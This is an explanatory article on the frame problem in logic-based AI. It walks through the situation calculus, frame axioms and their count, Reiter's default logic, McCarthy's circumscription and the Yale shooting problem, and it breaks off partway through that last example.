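# The frame problem in classical AI: why listing causes, effects and non-effects fails

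## How classical AI describes actions in logic

The frame problem in artificial intelligence is the problem of stating in logic what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. If a robot paints a block, the block's colour changes, but its position, the positions and colours of the other blocks, and nearly everything else in the world stay the same. People assume this without noticing, but a program that works by formal proof can rely only on its premises, and premises that cover all of this are hard to write concisely. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, it began as a narrow technical problem in logic-based AI. Philosophers later broadened it to ask whether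 anyone can, even in principle, limit the reasoning needed to work out an action's consequences.

The problem arose inside one particular plan for building an intelligent program, which goes back to McCarthy's work of the late 1950s.

### A program that acts on proofs

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. Programmers normally instruct a machine with a sequence of orders, but McCarthy wanted to instruct it the way people instruct each other, mostly with declarative sentences about the circumstances and a few imperatives about what they want. He granted that a machine carries out orders faster and needs no earlier knowledge to follow them. But the program can combine a declarative sentence with what it already holds and draw logical consequences. The meaning of declarative sentences also depends much less on their order, so afterthoughts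 are easy to add, and whoever adds a sentence needs to know little about what is already in the system.

McCarthy wanted a store of facts that a person could add to at any time without reading the rest. He also thought a program could learn a fact from experience only if someone could tell it that fact.

His worked example is a trip to the airport. The premises state that the speaker is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. Further premises state that one can walk between places at home and, if one is at the car, drive between places in the county. Another states the goal of being at the airport. The program is to take eight steps to derive from sixteen premises that walking to the car and then driving will reach the goal, and finally the sentence do(go(desk, car, walking)). Deriving this sentence starts the action.

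McCarthy's paper had a mixed reception. In the discussion printed with it, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel suggested that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He also objected to McCarthy's premise that the relation "at" is transitive, so that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", Bar-Hillel replied, then a long enough chain puts everything in the neighbourhood of everything else. The objection is fair, and it illustrates a general risk of McCarthy's plan. The program has no common sense beyond its premises, so it cannot detect that one of them is too loose.

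McCarthy and Hayes wrote their 1969 paper partly to answer Bar-Hillel's complaint about hidden philosophical presuppositions. They divided the task of building an intelligent machine into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the represented facts. The heuristic part is to find that solution with a mechanism that runs in practice. Their "reasoning program" would need both, because it searches for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem and executes it if it finds one. To isolate the epistemological part, they imagined a simpler "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". It does no searching. The experimenter gives it a proof step by step, and it checks the steps and acts when the proof is complete.

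The division helps to locate the frame problem. In its original form, the problem already affects the Missouri program, because if the premises are too weak, no proof exists for the experimenter to give it, even with unlimited time. Searching for proofs can also be slow, and people have often discussed the frame problem as if slowness were all of it.

McCarthy and Hayes mentioned simulating natural selection among computer programs as a way to get artificial intelligence without solving such problems. They noted that this approach had not yet had substantial success. They also thought it dangerous, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand might get out of control.

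### Situations, fluents and actions

In the airport example, the sentence at(I, desk) is true before the walk to the car and false afterwards, but the notation does not show when it holds. A program that compares the outcomes of several possible actions needs sentences tied to particular states of affairs. McCarthy (1963) gave a formal theory of this kind for the advice taker in *Situations, actions, and causal laws*, and the 1969 paper replaced it with a fuller version. The result is the situation calculus, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reasoning about Action and Change* as the first formalism devoted to reasoning about actions.

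The situation calculus uses first-order logic, the standard logic of individuals, their properties and their relations. In this section, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ∀ means "for all".

A *situation* is, in the words of McCarthy and Hayes, "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". (In some later versions the term means the history of actions that led to that state.) Nobody can describe such a state completely, so one names a situation, say s, and states only some facts about it, from which others follow. Situations need not be actual. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a Mr. Smith, who has been offered $250 for his car. He will not accept, but to refuse sensibly he has to work out some of what would be true if he did, so the calculus needs a name for a situation that will never occur.

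A *fluent* is anything whose value can differ from one situation to another. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation as an argument. Some fluents are true or false. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. Others have values such as the colour of a block or the time of day. Describing the world with fluents takes much less writing than listing its possible states. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off, which have 2¹⁰ = 1024 possible states but can be described with ten fluents.

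Actions enter through a function called result. In the 1969 paper it has three arguments, and result(p, σ, s) is the situation that comes about when person p carries out action or strategy σ, starting in s. One of the first laws that McCarthy and Hayes wrote with it concerns a safe. If p has a key in situation s, the key fits the safe, and p is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key. Where there is only one agent the first argument does no work, and later authors usually drop it. This leaves

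result(a, s)

for the situation after action a in situation s. Many later papers write do(a, s) for the same thing.

The function result(a, s) involves an idealisation. An action that nobody is going to take has no single definite outcome in the world itself, so the function is well defined only within some chosen representation of the world. McCarthy and Hayes imagined asking a man how he would feel tonight if he were to challenge someone to a duel tomorrow. He might well reply that he can't picture the state of mind in which he would do it. They called this limitation a blemish but kept the function because it made proofs about strategies short and clear.

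### Moving and painting blocks

The standard small example is a set of blocks that a robot can move and paint. This version comes from McCarthy's unfinished draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987). The two kinds of action are move(x, l), which moves block x to location l, and paint(x, c), which paints block x the colour c. The main fluents are loc(x, s), the location of x in situation s, and color(x, s), its colour in s.

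An *effect axiom* is a formula that gives what an action makes true or false. For moving it is

∀x ∀l ∀s [ clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l ]

This formula means that for any block x, location l and situation s, if the top of x is clear in s, l is clear in s, and x is not too heavy, then x is at l after the robot moves it there. The three conditions before the arrow are the *preconditions* of the action. The first two are fluents, since a block's top can be clear at one time and covered at another. The predicate tooheavy has no situation argument because a block's weight never changes in this small world.

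For painting the axiom is shorter:

∀x ∀c ∀s [ color(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c ]

After the robot paints x the colour c, the colour of x is c. To keep the example simple, the action has no preconditions, so the robot can paint any block at any time, even without paint.

The first axiom is a one-way implication, so it determines where the block ends up only when the preconditions hold. If one of them fails, for instance because the block is too heavy, the axiom is consistent with the block staying put or falling on the floor.

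Now take an initial situation S₀ with two blocks, A and B, both on a table, and an empty shelf:

loc(A, S₀) = Table
loc(B, S₀) = Table
color(A, S₀) = Red
clear(top(A), S₀)
clear(Shelf, S₀)
¬tooheavy(A)

Suppose the goal is to have A on the shelf. Putting A for x, Shelf for l and S₀ for s in the first effect axiom gives a conditional whose three preconditions are all on the list. So it follows that

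loc(A, result(move(A, Shelf), S₀)) = Shelf

This is a complete proof that the one-step plan "move A to the shelf" reaches the goal, and the program has it before anything has moved. For longer plans one nests the terms. The situation after moving A to the shelf and then painting it blue is

result(paint(A, Blue), result(move(A, Shelf), S₀))

and the painting axiom yields at once that A is blue there.

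### What follows from a set of premises

The frame problem depends on the exact meaning of "it follows that" in logic. An interpretation of a set of sentences fixes which things exist, which thing each name stands for, and which things each predicate is true of. An interpretation that makes every sentence in the set true is a *model* of the set. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises. McCarthy and Hayes gave a method for constructing, from a strategy and a goal, a sentence that the axioms entail exactly when the strategy achieves the goal.

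This standard is demanding because a conclusion must be true in every model of the axioms, so one model in which it is false is enough to block it. The person who writes the axioms has one world in mind, with an ordinary table and ordinary blocks, but the axioms have many other models. Some of these are unsurprising. The premises above leave the colour of B open, so B is green in some models and red in others, and the premises entail neither. Others are models that no sensible person would think of. For example, the premises include color(A, S₀) = Red, but they don't entail that A is not blue in S₀, because no premise rules out that "Red" and "Blue" are two names for one colour. In a model where they are, A is blue. The conclusion that A is not blue follows only if we add the premise Red ≠ Blue.

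The person writing the axioms may find such a model absurd, but in classical logic only a further premise can exclude it.

Adding a premise to a set of sentences can rule out some of its models but cannot add new ones, because any model of the larger set is also a model of the smaller. A conclusion that was true in all the original models is therefore true in all those that remain. This makes first-order logic *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

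For example, the premises above entail that A is on the shelf after the move. Adding "A is glued to the table" does not change this, because being unglued is not a precondition of moving. Suppose we also add that a glued block stays where it is whatever the robot does, and that the table and the shelf are different places. The premises now contradict each other, so they have no models and entail every sentence, including that A is on the shelf. The only way to withdraw the conclusion is to change one of the earlier sentences.

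This fits poorly with McCarthy's original hope. Monotonicity protects a store of facts in one way, since a new fact never invalidates an old proof. But it also prevents a new fact from correcting an old conclusion, and people routinely correct their conclusions when they learn something new. Non-monotonic logics, in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion, were developed later in response.

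### Where the name comes from

The word "frame" misleads many readers because in AI it usually brings to mind Marvin Minsky's frames, which are data structures for stereotyped situations, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details. *Minsky's Frame System Theory* is a 1975 conference paper on these frames, which date from the 1970s, but the frame problem already had its name in 1969. *The Frame Problem*, a University of Texas at Austin course page, states that the problem "has nothing to do with frames".

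McCarthy explained the origin in *The Frame Problem Today*. The name comes from the coordinate frames of geometry, or from the state vectors of computer science. A coordinate frame locates a point by a list of numbers, and one can change the first number while the second and third stay as they were. A state vector is a similar list, which holds the current value of every variable in a running program. McCarthy had earlier written axioms for what happens when a program assigns a new value to a variable. Let c(var, ξ) be the contents of variable var in state ξ, and let a(var, val, ξ) be the state after var receives the value val. Two of the axioms are

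c(var, a(var, val, ξ)) = val
var₁ ≠ var → c(var₁, a(var, val, ξ)) = c(var₁, ξ)

The first gives the assigned variable its new value. The second leaves every other variable unchanged, for any assignment.

The first remedy McCarthy and Hayes suggested, in 1969, was to declare that certain fluents belong to a frame and to describe an action by listing only the fluents it changes. All other fluents in the frame are assumed to keep their values. Painting a block, for example, changes only the fluent for its colour.

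By 1987 McCarthy had doubts about both the remedy and the name. He thought "persistence problem", which others had begun to use, was perhaps a better name. His main objection to the remedy goes back to the advice taker. If every new fluent must belong to a frame, whoever tells the system about the fluent must also know about the frame, unless some general mechanism attaches new facts to the right frames. Either way, people could no longer simply add facts one at a time.

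## Why stating effects is not enough, and how frame axioms multiply

The plan of moving one block to a shelf had a short proof because the premises stated every fact the proof needed about the initial situation. The proof of a two-step plan also needs facts about the situation after the first step, and effect axioms often don't supply them. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem in 1969, when they tried to prove that a person can start a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it.

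### The telephone proof

A caller p wants to talk to a person q. Rapaport (2001), in notes for a computer science course, restates the proof in seven premises, which in words are:

1. In the initial situation, p has a phone book.
2. In the initial situation, the phone book lists q.
3. In any situation, if p has the phone book and it lists q, then after p looks q up, p's idea of q's number is q's real number.
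4. In any situation, if q is at home and p has a telephone, then p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number.
5. In the initial situation, q is at home.
6. The object called Telephone is a telephone.
7. In the initial situation, p has Telephone.

After p looks up q's number and then dials the number p has in mind, the conclusion should be that p and q are in conversation.

Let S₀ be the initial situation and S₁ the situation after the look-up. From premises 1, 2 and 3 it follows that p has the right number in S₁. To apply premise 4 to the dialling, which starts in S₁, we also need q to be at home and p to have the telephone in S₁. Premises 5 and 7 give these facts only for S₀, so the proof cannot continue. The premises do not rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear or sends q out of the house.

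The premises entail that dialling q's number in S₀ would start a conversation. The caller's only difficulty in S₀ is not knowing the number. Looking it up removes that difficulty, but the premises don't entail that the other conditions still hold afterwards.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by strengthening premise 3. In the new version, after p looks up q, p knows q's number and still has whatever p had before, and q is still where q was before. Schubert (1990) recounts in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that they deplored how ad hoc this move was and how many axioms it would lead to. The new premise fits this one plan very closely. Suppose p wants to look up two friends before ringing either. The premise guarantees only that the person being looked up stays in place, so the first friend may leave home during the second look-up. It also doesn't follow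 that the phone book still lists the second friend after the first look-up.

Schubert adds that conditions of this kind are implausible where there is more than one agent, because q may well go out while p is reading the phone book. (A call can also fail in ways that no premise mentions, which is a separate problem.)

The missing facts can also block a conclusion about something that does change. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, uses a murder mystery in which a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea and she drinks it. Under one effect axiom, mixing in the milk makes the tea poisoned. Under another, a living person who drinks something poisoned dies. The aunt's death still does not follow, because the second axiom applies only to someone who is alive when drinking, and no premise guarantees that she is still alive after her nephew mixes in the milk.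 To prove that she dies, one must add an axiom that people survive the mixing of substances.

### A block that changes colour when it moves

That one attempt at a proof fails does not show that there is no proof. To show this we need a countermodel, meaning a model of the premises in which the conclusion is false. The block example from the previous section allows a simple one. Suppose the robot paints block A blue and then moves it to the shelf:

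S₁ = result(paint(A, Blue), S₀)
S₂ = result(move(A, Shelf), S₁)

Anyone would expect A to be blue and on the shelf in S₂. In a world where the robot's gripper always has wet green paint on it, however, painting would work normally, but moving a block would leave it green as well as take it to the right place.

Every premise is true in this world. The effect axiom for painting requires a block to have its new colour immediately after the robot paints it, and it does. The effect axiom for moving concerns only location, and the block reaches its destination. The remaining premises describe S₀, before the robot has done anything. The premise Green ≠ Blue would also be true if we added it. Yet A is green in S₂, so the premises do not entail that A is blue in S₂, and no proof of it exists.

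The premises do not even entail that A is on the shelf. To move A there, the robot needs the top of A and the shelf to be clear. The premises state that both are clear in S₀, but the move starts in S₁. If the robot always left its brush on top of a block it had painted, the top of A would not be clear in S₁, and the axiom for moving would not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses a simpler version in which moving has no preconditions, so the new position does follow and only the colour is in doubt.

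### The frame axioms for moving and painting

A frame axiom is a formula stating that an action leaves a given fluent unchanged. In *The Frame Problem Today*, the 1987 draft from which the block example comes, McCarthy gives four of them. They hold for all blocks x and y, locations l, colours c and situations s:

color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)
y ≠ x → loc(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = loc(y, s)
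loc(y, result(paint(x, c), s)) = loc(y, s)
y ≠ x → color(y, result(paint(x, c), s)) = color(y, s)

Moving a block doesn't change any block's colour or any other block's location, and painting a block doesn't change any block's location or any other block's colour. The world with the green gripper is no longer a model, because A has the same colour in S₂ as in S₁, where it is blue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's version needs only two frame axioms: an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, and it keeps its position when someone paints it. Two are enough because the example has a single object. If there is a second block, B, moving A changes A's location but not B's, so moving needs a frame axiom even for location, the property it changes. The encyclopedia's two axioms also apply only to the object that someone moves or paints, so they don't rule out B changing colour when the robot moves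 A.

McCarthy claims in his draft to give "a full statement" of what doesn't change when an action occurs. The four axioms do this for location and colour, but none of them mentions the fluent *clear*, which shows how easy it is to leave something out even in an example this small. The world in which the robot leaves its brush on the block is therefore still a model. Defining a clear top as one with no block on it would exclude that world, because clearness would then follow from the locations of the blocks. Otherwise, *clear* needs its own frame axioms.

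Frame axioms for clear would come in pairs, because clear is true or false. In *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, a lecture partly based on slides by the logician Ray Reiter, Soutchanski (2025) distinguishes positive frame axioms from negative ones. A positive frame axiom states that a true fluent stays true. For instance, a clear block is still clear after the robot moves it to the table. A negative one states that a false fluent stays false, so a covered block is still covered after the robot takes a block off some other block. Neither axiom follows from the other. Location and colour don't need pairs, since an equation such as color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s) carries over any value.

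### Counting the axioms

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that with n actions and m fluents one might have to write mn conditions, one for each pair of an action and a fluent. If every fluent is true or false and needs both a positive and a negative frame axiom, the worst case is about 2mn, the figure Soutchanski gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia's estimate is "almost MN", because all but a few of the pairs are non-effects.

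The following table shows this for invented cases in which each action affects exactly two fluents. The last column applies if every non-effect needs both a positive and a negative axiom.

| Actions | Fluents | Pairs | Effects | Non-effects | Frame axioms, positive and negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 360 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 200 | 19,800 | 39,600 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 3,996,000 |

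From the first row to the second, the number of effects grows tenfold and the number of non-effects 110-fold. Each action changes the same two fluents no matter how many others there are, so each new fluent adds mostly non-effects. If some pairs in the "Effects" column also need a frame axiom for other objects, as moving and location did, the total number of frame axioms is closer to mn.

The basic count of frame axioms grows with the number of actions times the number of fluents, so doubling both quadruples it. With 100 actions, one more true-or-false fluent adds at most 200 axioms. People sometimes describe this growth as exponential, and *Frame Axioms*, a UT Austin course page, puts the requirement at "a combinatoric number" of axioms. The confusion may come from the number of possible states of the world, which does grow exponentially because each true-or-false fluent doubles it. But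 a frame axiom holds in every situation, so nobody has to write it again for each state.

The number of frame axioms can grow exponentially if, for example, actions can happen at the same time. The basic situation calculus does not allow this, as Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their lecture slides. Schubert shows the problem with a frame axiom stating that a robot holding an object still holds it after walking. If the robot can drop the object while walking, the axiom can fail. Someone might then write separate axioms for every set of simultaneous actions. Ten actions form 1,023 non-empty sets, which with 20 fluents makes 20,460 pairs of action set and fluent. A hundred actions form more than 10³⁰ sets.

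### What quantifiers save

The four block axioms cover far more than four facts. Suppose there are 100 blocks, 10 locations and 5 colours. The robot then has 1,000 possible moves and 500 possible paintings. Each block has one location and one colour, which makes 200 properties in all, so there are 300,000 ways to pair an action with a block's location or colour. The action sets the value in 1,500 of these pairs and leaves it alone in the other 298,500. The four axioms cover all 298,500, in every situation, because the variables x, y, l, c and s range over everything of the right kind. For the same reason, adding another thousand blocks requires no new frame axioms.

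So the n and m in the count are the numbers of kinds of action and kinds of property. Quantifying over blocks does not remove the need for new axioms when someone adds an action such as washing or dyeing, or a property such as temperature. Each new kind of action needs its own frame axioms for colour, location, temperature and the other properties.

Quantifying over fluents would help more. Ordinary first-order logic doesn't allow this directly, because a fluent is a predicate or function and variables range only over objects. But one can *reify* fluents, which means treating them as objects that the logic can name. Schubert credits the logician Robert Kowalski with showing in 1979 that this collapses all the frame axioms for a given action into one. The axiom for moving x might be that every fluent except the location of x keeps its value. But each axiom must list every fluent that its action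 changes. If *clear* is one of the fluents, the axiom for moving x is wrong, because moving a block covers one place and uncovers another.

Reified fluents also need premises to tell them apart. To apply the axiom to A's colour, the program must be able to prove that A's colour and A's location are different fluents. McCarthy noticed that n fluents seem to need on the order of n² inequalities, and left it as an exercise for the reader to do the same with about n axioms. One way is to give each fluent its own number, which takes n axioms. The program can then prove that two fluents are different by showing that their numbers differ.

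Another method is to sort actions and fluents into groups. *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* assigns each of them an "aspect" and adds a general axiom that actions of one aspect do not interfere with fluents of certain other aspects. If n actions share one aspect, m fluents share another, and the actions don't interfere with the fluents, then m + n + 2 short axioms replace mn frame axioms. For 10 actions and 20 fluents that is 32 instead of 200, and for 100 actions and 200 fluents it is 302 instead of 20,000. The saving depends on the world falling into such groups, because the general axiom is false if even one of the actions affects one of the fluents.

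One can also quantify over actions. Successor state axioms, a later solution, are based on this approach. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, they require roughly as many axioms as there are fluents.

### The cost of writing the axioms

In a 1986 outline of *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy wrote that one can simply give the frame axioms when there are only a few actions and properties. But for a general database of common sense knowledge, he thought writing out mn axioms was "unreasonable and even infeasible".

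He also argued from human performance that it must be unnecessary. People are not conscious of large numbers of frame facts, and they do not mention them when they describe an action. The point about consciousness is rather weak, since people may know many things without being conscious of them. What people say is better evidence, because a listener who hears about an action for the first time cannot have a stored list of what it leaves unchanged, yet still draws sensible conclusions about those things.

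*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* describes a reasonable solution to the frame problem as a systematic procedure for generating the frame axioms from the effect axioms. In the table's middle row, a person could in principle write the 200 effects and have a program generate the 19,800 non-effects. But the procedure is only safe if the list of effects is complete. If the person forgot one, the program would generate a false frame axiom in its place.

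People who write frame axioms by hand have to think of every one, and omissions are hard to notice because a missing axiom does not make the premises inconsistent. The program just fails to find a proof, as in the telephone example, and the designer cannot tell from that failure alone whether the plan is bad or the axioms are incomplete.

### The cost of proving that something is still true

Even if someone has written all the frame axioms correctly, the program still has to use them. Thielscher therefore separates the representational frame problem, which is the effort of specifying non-effects, from the inferential frame problem, which is the effort of computing them. To prove that a property still holds in a later situation, the program has to apply an axiom for each action in between, and it has to do this separately for each property. A proof that needs 50 unchanged facts after 1,000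 actions would take 50,000 such steps.

This was a practical difficulty early on. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) described a robot system at the Stanford Research Institute that planned by proving theorems in first-order logic. A major disadvantage was that it had to re-establish all the unchanged and irrelevant properties of the world after every transition.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this into a general criticism of logic. He expected most steps of a proof about time to go into showing that something was still true. In notes attached to the 1987 draft, McCarthy replied that calling such proofs impractical could mean that they are hard to find or that they are necessarily long. He set out to answer only the claim about length.

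He imagined a robot that needs to prove that a proposition still holds after 1,000 actions, none of which affected it. Taking the actions one at a time may need 1,000 steps. But if the logic can also name sets of fluents and sequences of actions, it can state that a sequence affects only fluents in a certain set whenever each of its actions does. For example, if all 1,000 actions move blocks, a general theorem shows that they can change only the locations of blocks. A single step then proves that no block has changed colour, and the proof would be just as short for a million moves. In the 1986 outline McCarthy had noted a similar case, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player transfers a stack of disks from one peg to another. Solving the puzzle doesn't change the colours of the disks, and nobody needs to check this move by move.

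McCarthy anticipated the objection that such an axiomatization would be ad hoc, designed by someone who already knew what the program would have to prove. He answered with the general principle that a logic that can name objects of some type should also be able to name sets and sequences of them. He conceded that his full proposal required more than anyone had yet put into an AI program, or even into a set of axioms for AI.

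The reply seems right about the length of the proof, but the program must know that all 1,000 actions are moves. If it has only an arbitrary list of actions, checking this may take 1,000 steps. The reply also depends on actions falling into natural classes. McCarthy predicted that someone would prove what he called "a damnfool complexity theorem" about a world without such classes, where which actions affect which fluents is random and every effect depends on the values of all the fluents. In that world a proof might have to trace every fluent through the whole sequence. This did not trouble him, because people could not easily tell what had changed in such a world either. A short proof may also be hard to find, which is the part of McDermott's complaint that McCarthy chose not to discuss.

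### The cost of changing the axioms later

Soutchanski lists modularity among the things that frame axioms make difficult. Someone who extends a theory would like to add only the new effects. But with the 100 actions and 200 fluents in the table's middle row, a new action that affects two fluents needs 198 statements of non-effects as well as two of effects. A new fluent that only one existing action affects needs 99 statements that the other actions do not change it, so whoever adds it must know about all 100 actions. The old axioms can stay as they are in both cases.

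Exceptions are worse, because they make old axioms false. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint. Suppose the pot contains blue paint, and someone adds an effect axiom for it:

color(x, result(move(x, Pot), s)) = Blue

McCarthy's frame axiom for colour states that moving a block to *any* location leaves every block's colour as it was. If A is red in S₀ and Red ≠ Blue, then after the robot moves A into the pot, A is both red and not red. The premises now contradict each other, as they did with the glued block, so somebody has to find the old axiom and rewrite it:

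(y ≠ x ∨ l ≠ Pot) → color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)

The symbol ∨ means "or". A block now keeps its colour during a move unless the robot moves that block to the pot. This also affects old proofs, because to show that A is still red after a move to the shelf, the program now needs the premise that the shelf is not the pot. If someone later thinks of a freshly painted shelf or a leaking gripper, the condition before the arrow has to grow again.

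According to the abstract of *The Frame Problem Today*, the frame problem is easy to solve in a program with a fixed set of actions and fluents, and most acute in one that must accept descriptions of new ones. McDermott had said that the frame problem was mainly a difficulty for the logical approach and that AI practitioners did not know about it. McCarthy agreed that most of them could avoid it, because in 1987 most of them did not build systems that could learn about new fluents. He gave the example of STRIPS, a planning program that solved the problem. Its solution limited it to expressing facts about a single situation, so it could not compare one situation with another.

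Rewriting the frame axiom for each new exception is not good enough for McCarthy's more ambitious kind of system, because nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that it was reasonable to conclude that blocks generally keep their colour when they move, before anyone thought of the pot of paint. Expressing that conclusion requires a rule that applies unless there is evidence of an exception, which a monotonic logic does not allow.

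## Assuming that things stay the same by default

The rule needed for the pot of paint example is easy to state in English: a block keeps its colour when it moves unless there is evidence that something has changed it. The general version, that any fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, is often called the common sense law of inertia.

A monotonic logic cannot express the rule that things stay the same by default. Under that rule, a conclusion that follows from some premises must stop following when an exception is added, but in a monotonic logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

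Writing the exceptions into the rule doesn't help. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), gives the example of birds, which fly unless they are penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. Even if the list were complete, a program that knows only that Tweety is a bird could not conclude that she flies, because it would first have to prove that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any of the others. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, consider replacing the list with the single condition that the case is not abnormal. The program would then have to prove that Tweety is not abnormal, which it also cannot do. People conclude that Tweety flies partly because they have no information about an exception, but in classical logic a lack of information can never justify a conclusion.

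According to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), many researchers in the early 1980s believed that a non-monotonic logic would solve the frame problem. Two of their proposals have had the most influence on later work on the problem.

### Reiter's frame default

The basic idea comes from the computer scientist Erik Sandewall, who in 1972 proposed an operator UNLESS, where UNLESS(W) means that W has no proof. He used it to replace the frame axioms with a single rule of inference: something stays the same after an action unless it can be proved to have changed. Reiter restated this rule in his own notation in 1978 and gave an example. To show that a cube is still in its place after the robot paints a box, the program tries to prove that the cube is no longer there, and fails.

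The difficulty is that what a program can prove depends on which defaults it has already applied, so the rule is circular. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which became a journal article in 1980, found a way round this. A default rule in his logic has three parts:

α : M β / γ

It means that if one believes α, and β is consistent with everything one believes, then one may conclude γ. The letter M stands for "it is consistent to assume". The *frame default* is the rule

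R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))

where f(x, s) is the situation after action f on object x in situation s. If x has property R in s, and it is consistent to assume that x still has it after the action, then x still has it.

Reiter defines "everything one believes" by guessing any set of sentences E and checking it. To check E, one discards every default whose M-condition contradicts E, treats the remaining defaults as ordinary rules of inference without their M-conditions, and derives everything that follows from the premises. If the result is exactly E, then E is an *extension*, which is an acceptable set of beliefs.

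Suppose that block A is red and the robot moves it to the shelf. The premises and the frame default then have an extension in which A is still red. Now add that the shelf has wet blue paint on it, and add an effect axiom that moving a block there turns it blue. A can no longer be red after the move, so the default that it stays red no longer applies. The extension now contains the sentence that A is blue, and none of the old axioms had to be rewritten.

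A set of premises and defaults can have more than one extension. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) repeats the usual example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not, Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Reiter thought a reasoner should pick one extension and work within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that no procedure can isolate a single extension. They counted a sentence as a conclusion only if it belongs to every extension, which is known as sceptical inference. By this standard, nothing follows about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

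Default logic is also harder to compute with. In ordinary first-order logic, a program that searches for long enough will find a proof of any sentence that follows from the premises. Brewka and colleagues point out that no program can do this for first-order default logic. Applying a default requires establishing that something does *not* follow, and first-order logic has no general procedure for that.

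Reiter compared the frame default with the way people read an airline schedule. If the schedule shows no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Moscow, they conclude that there isn't one, which saves the airline from printing all the flights it doesn't run. But this conclusion is safe only if the schedule is complete. Similarly, if someone forgot to write down an effect, a program using the frame default will conclude that nothing changed.

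### McCarthy's circumscription

McCarthy's solution keeps the ordinary notation of first-order logic but changes which models count. Treat fluents as objects, and let holds(f, s) mean that fluent f is true in situation s. The persistence assumption becomes an axiom with an escape clause:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

Ab stands for "abnormal", and Ab(f, a, s) means that something about doing a in s stops f from being true. For each effect that makes a fluent false, one adds an axiom marking the case as abnormal. Going to sleep, for example, is abnormal with respect to being awake.

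On its own the axiom is useless for the same reason as the rule about abnormal birds, since nothing entails that a case is *not* abnormal. McCarthy therefore considered only the *minimal* models, in which Ab is true of as little as the axioms allow. If A(Ab) is the conjunction of all the axioms, its circumscription is

A(Ab) ∧ ¬∃q [ A(q) ∧ q < Ab ]

Here ∃ means "there is", and q < Ab means that Ab is true of everything q is true of, and of something else as well. So the formula requires that no smaller predicate could replace Ab in the axioms. It belongs to second-order logic because it quantifies over predicates as well as objects. Adding a premise can remove an old conclusion, because models that were not minimal before can become minimal, and a conclusion that was true in all the old minimal models may be false in one of the new ones.

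Here, "smaller" means that one set is contained in another, not just that it has fewer members. If one model has a single abnormality, a, and another has two, b and c, neither set contains the other, so both models can be minimal.

McCarthy tried his method on an example about moving and painting blocks. As Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), he hoped that the four frame axioms would hold in all minimal models without anyone having to write them. But in some minimal models they did not all hold. A much simpler example than the blocks made this problem famous.

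### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott complained that logicians had studied non-monotonic logics in technical detail while practical researchers used default rules by intuition. Hardly anyone, they said, had written down axioms for a practical problem and checked what followed. They did this for a scenario in which a person is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Later authors call the victim Fred.

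Besides the persistence axiom, there are three premises:

holds(Alive, S₀)
holds(Loaded, result(Load, s))
holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ holds(Dead, result(Shoot, s))

Fred is alive in the initial situation, S₀. S₁ is the situation after someone loads the gun, S₂ the situation after waiting, and S₃ the situation after shooting. Loading the gun always makes it loaded. Shooting the loaded gun is abnormal with respect to Fred's staying alive, and he is dead afterwards. No premise covers waiting, because nothing of interest is supposed to happen during it.

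Two minimal models fit these premises:

| | Expected model | Model with the unloaded gun |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S₁, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | Ab(Alive, Shoot, S₂) | Ab(Loaded, Wait, S₁) |

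The last row covers only the three events that take place. (The third premise also makes a shot fired in S₁ abnormal, but that is true in both models.)

We get the expected model by starting at S₀ and assuming at each step that everything is normal if possible. Loading does not affect Fred, and waiting affects neither Fred nor the gun, so the gun is loaded in S₂ and the shot has to be abnormal.

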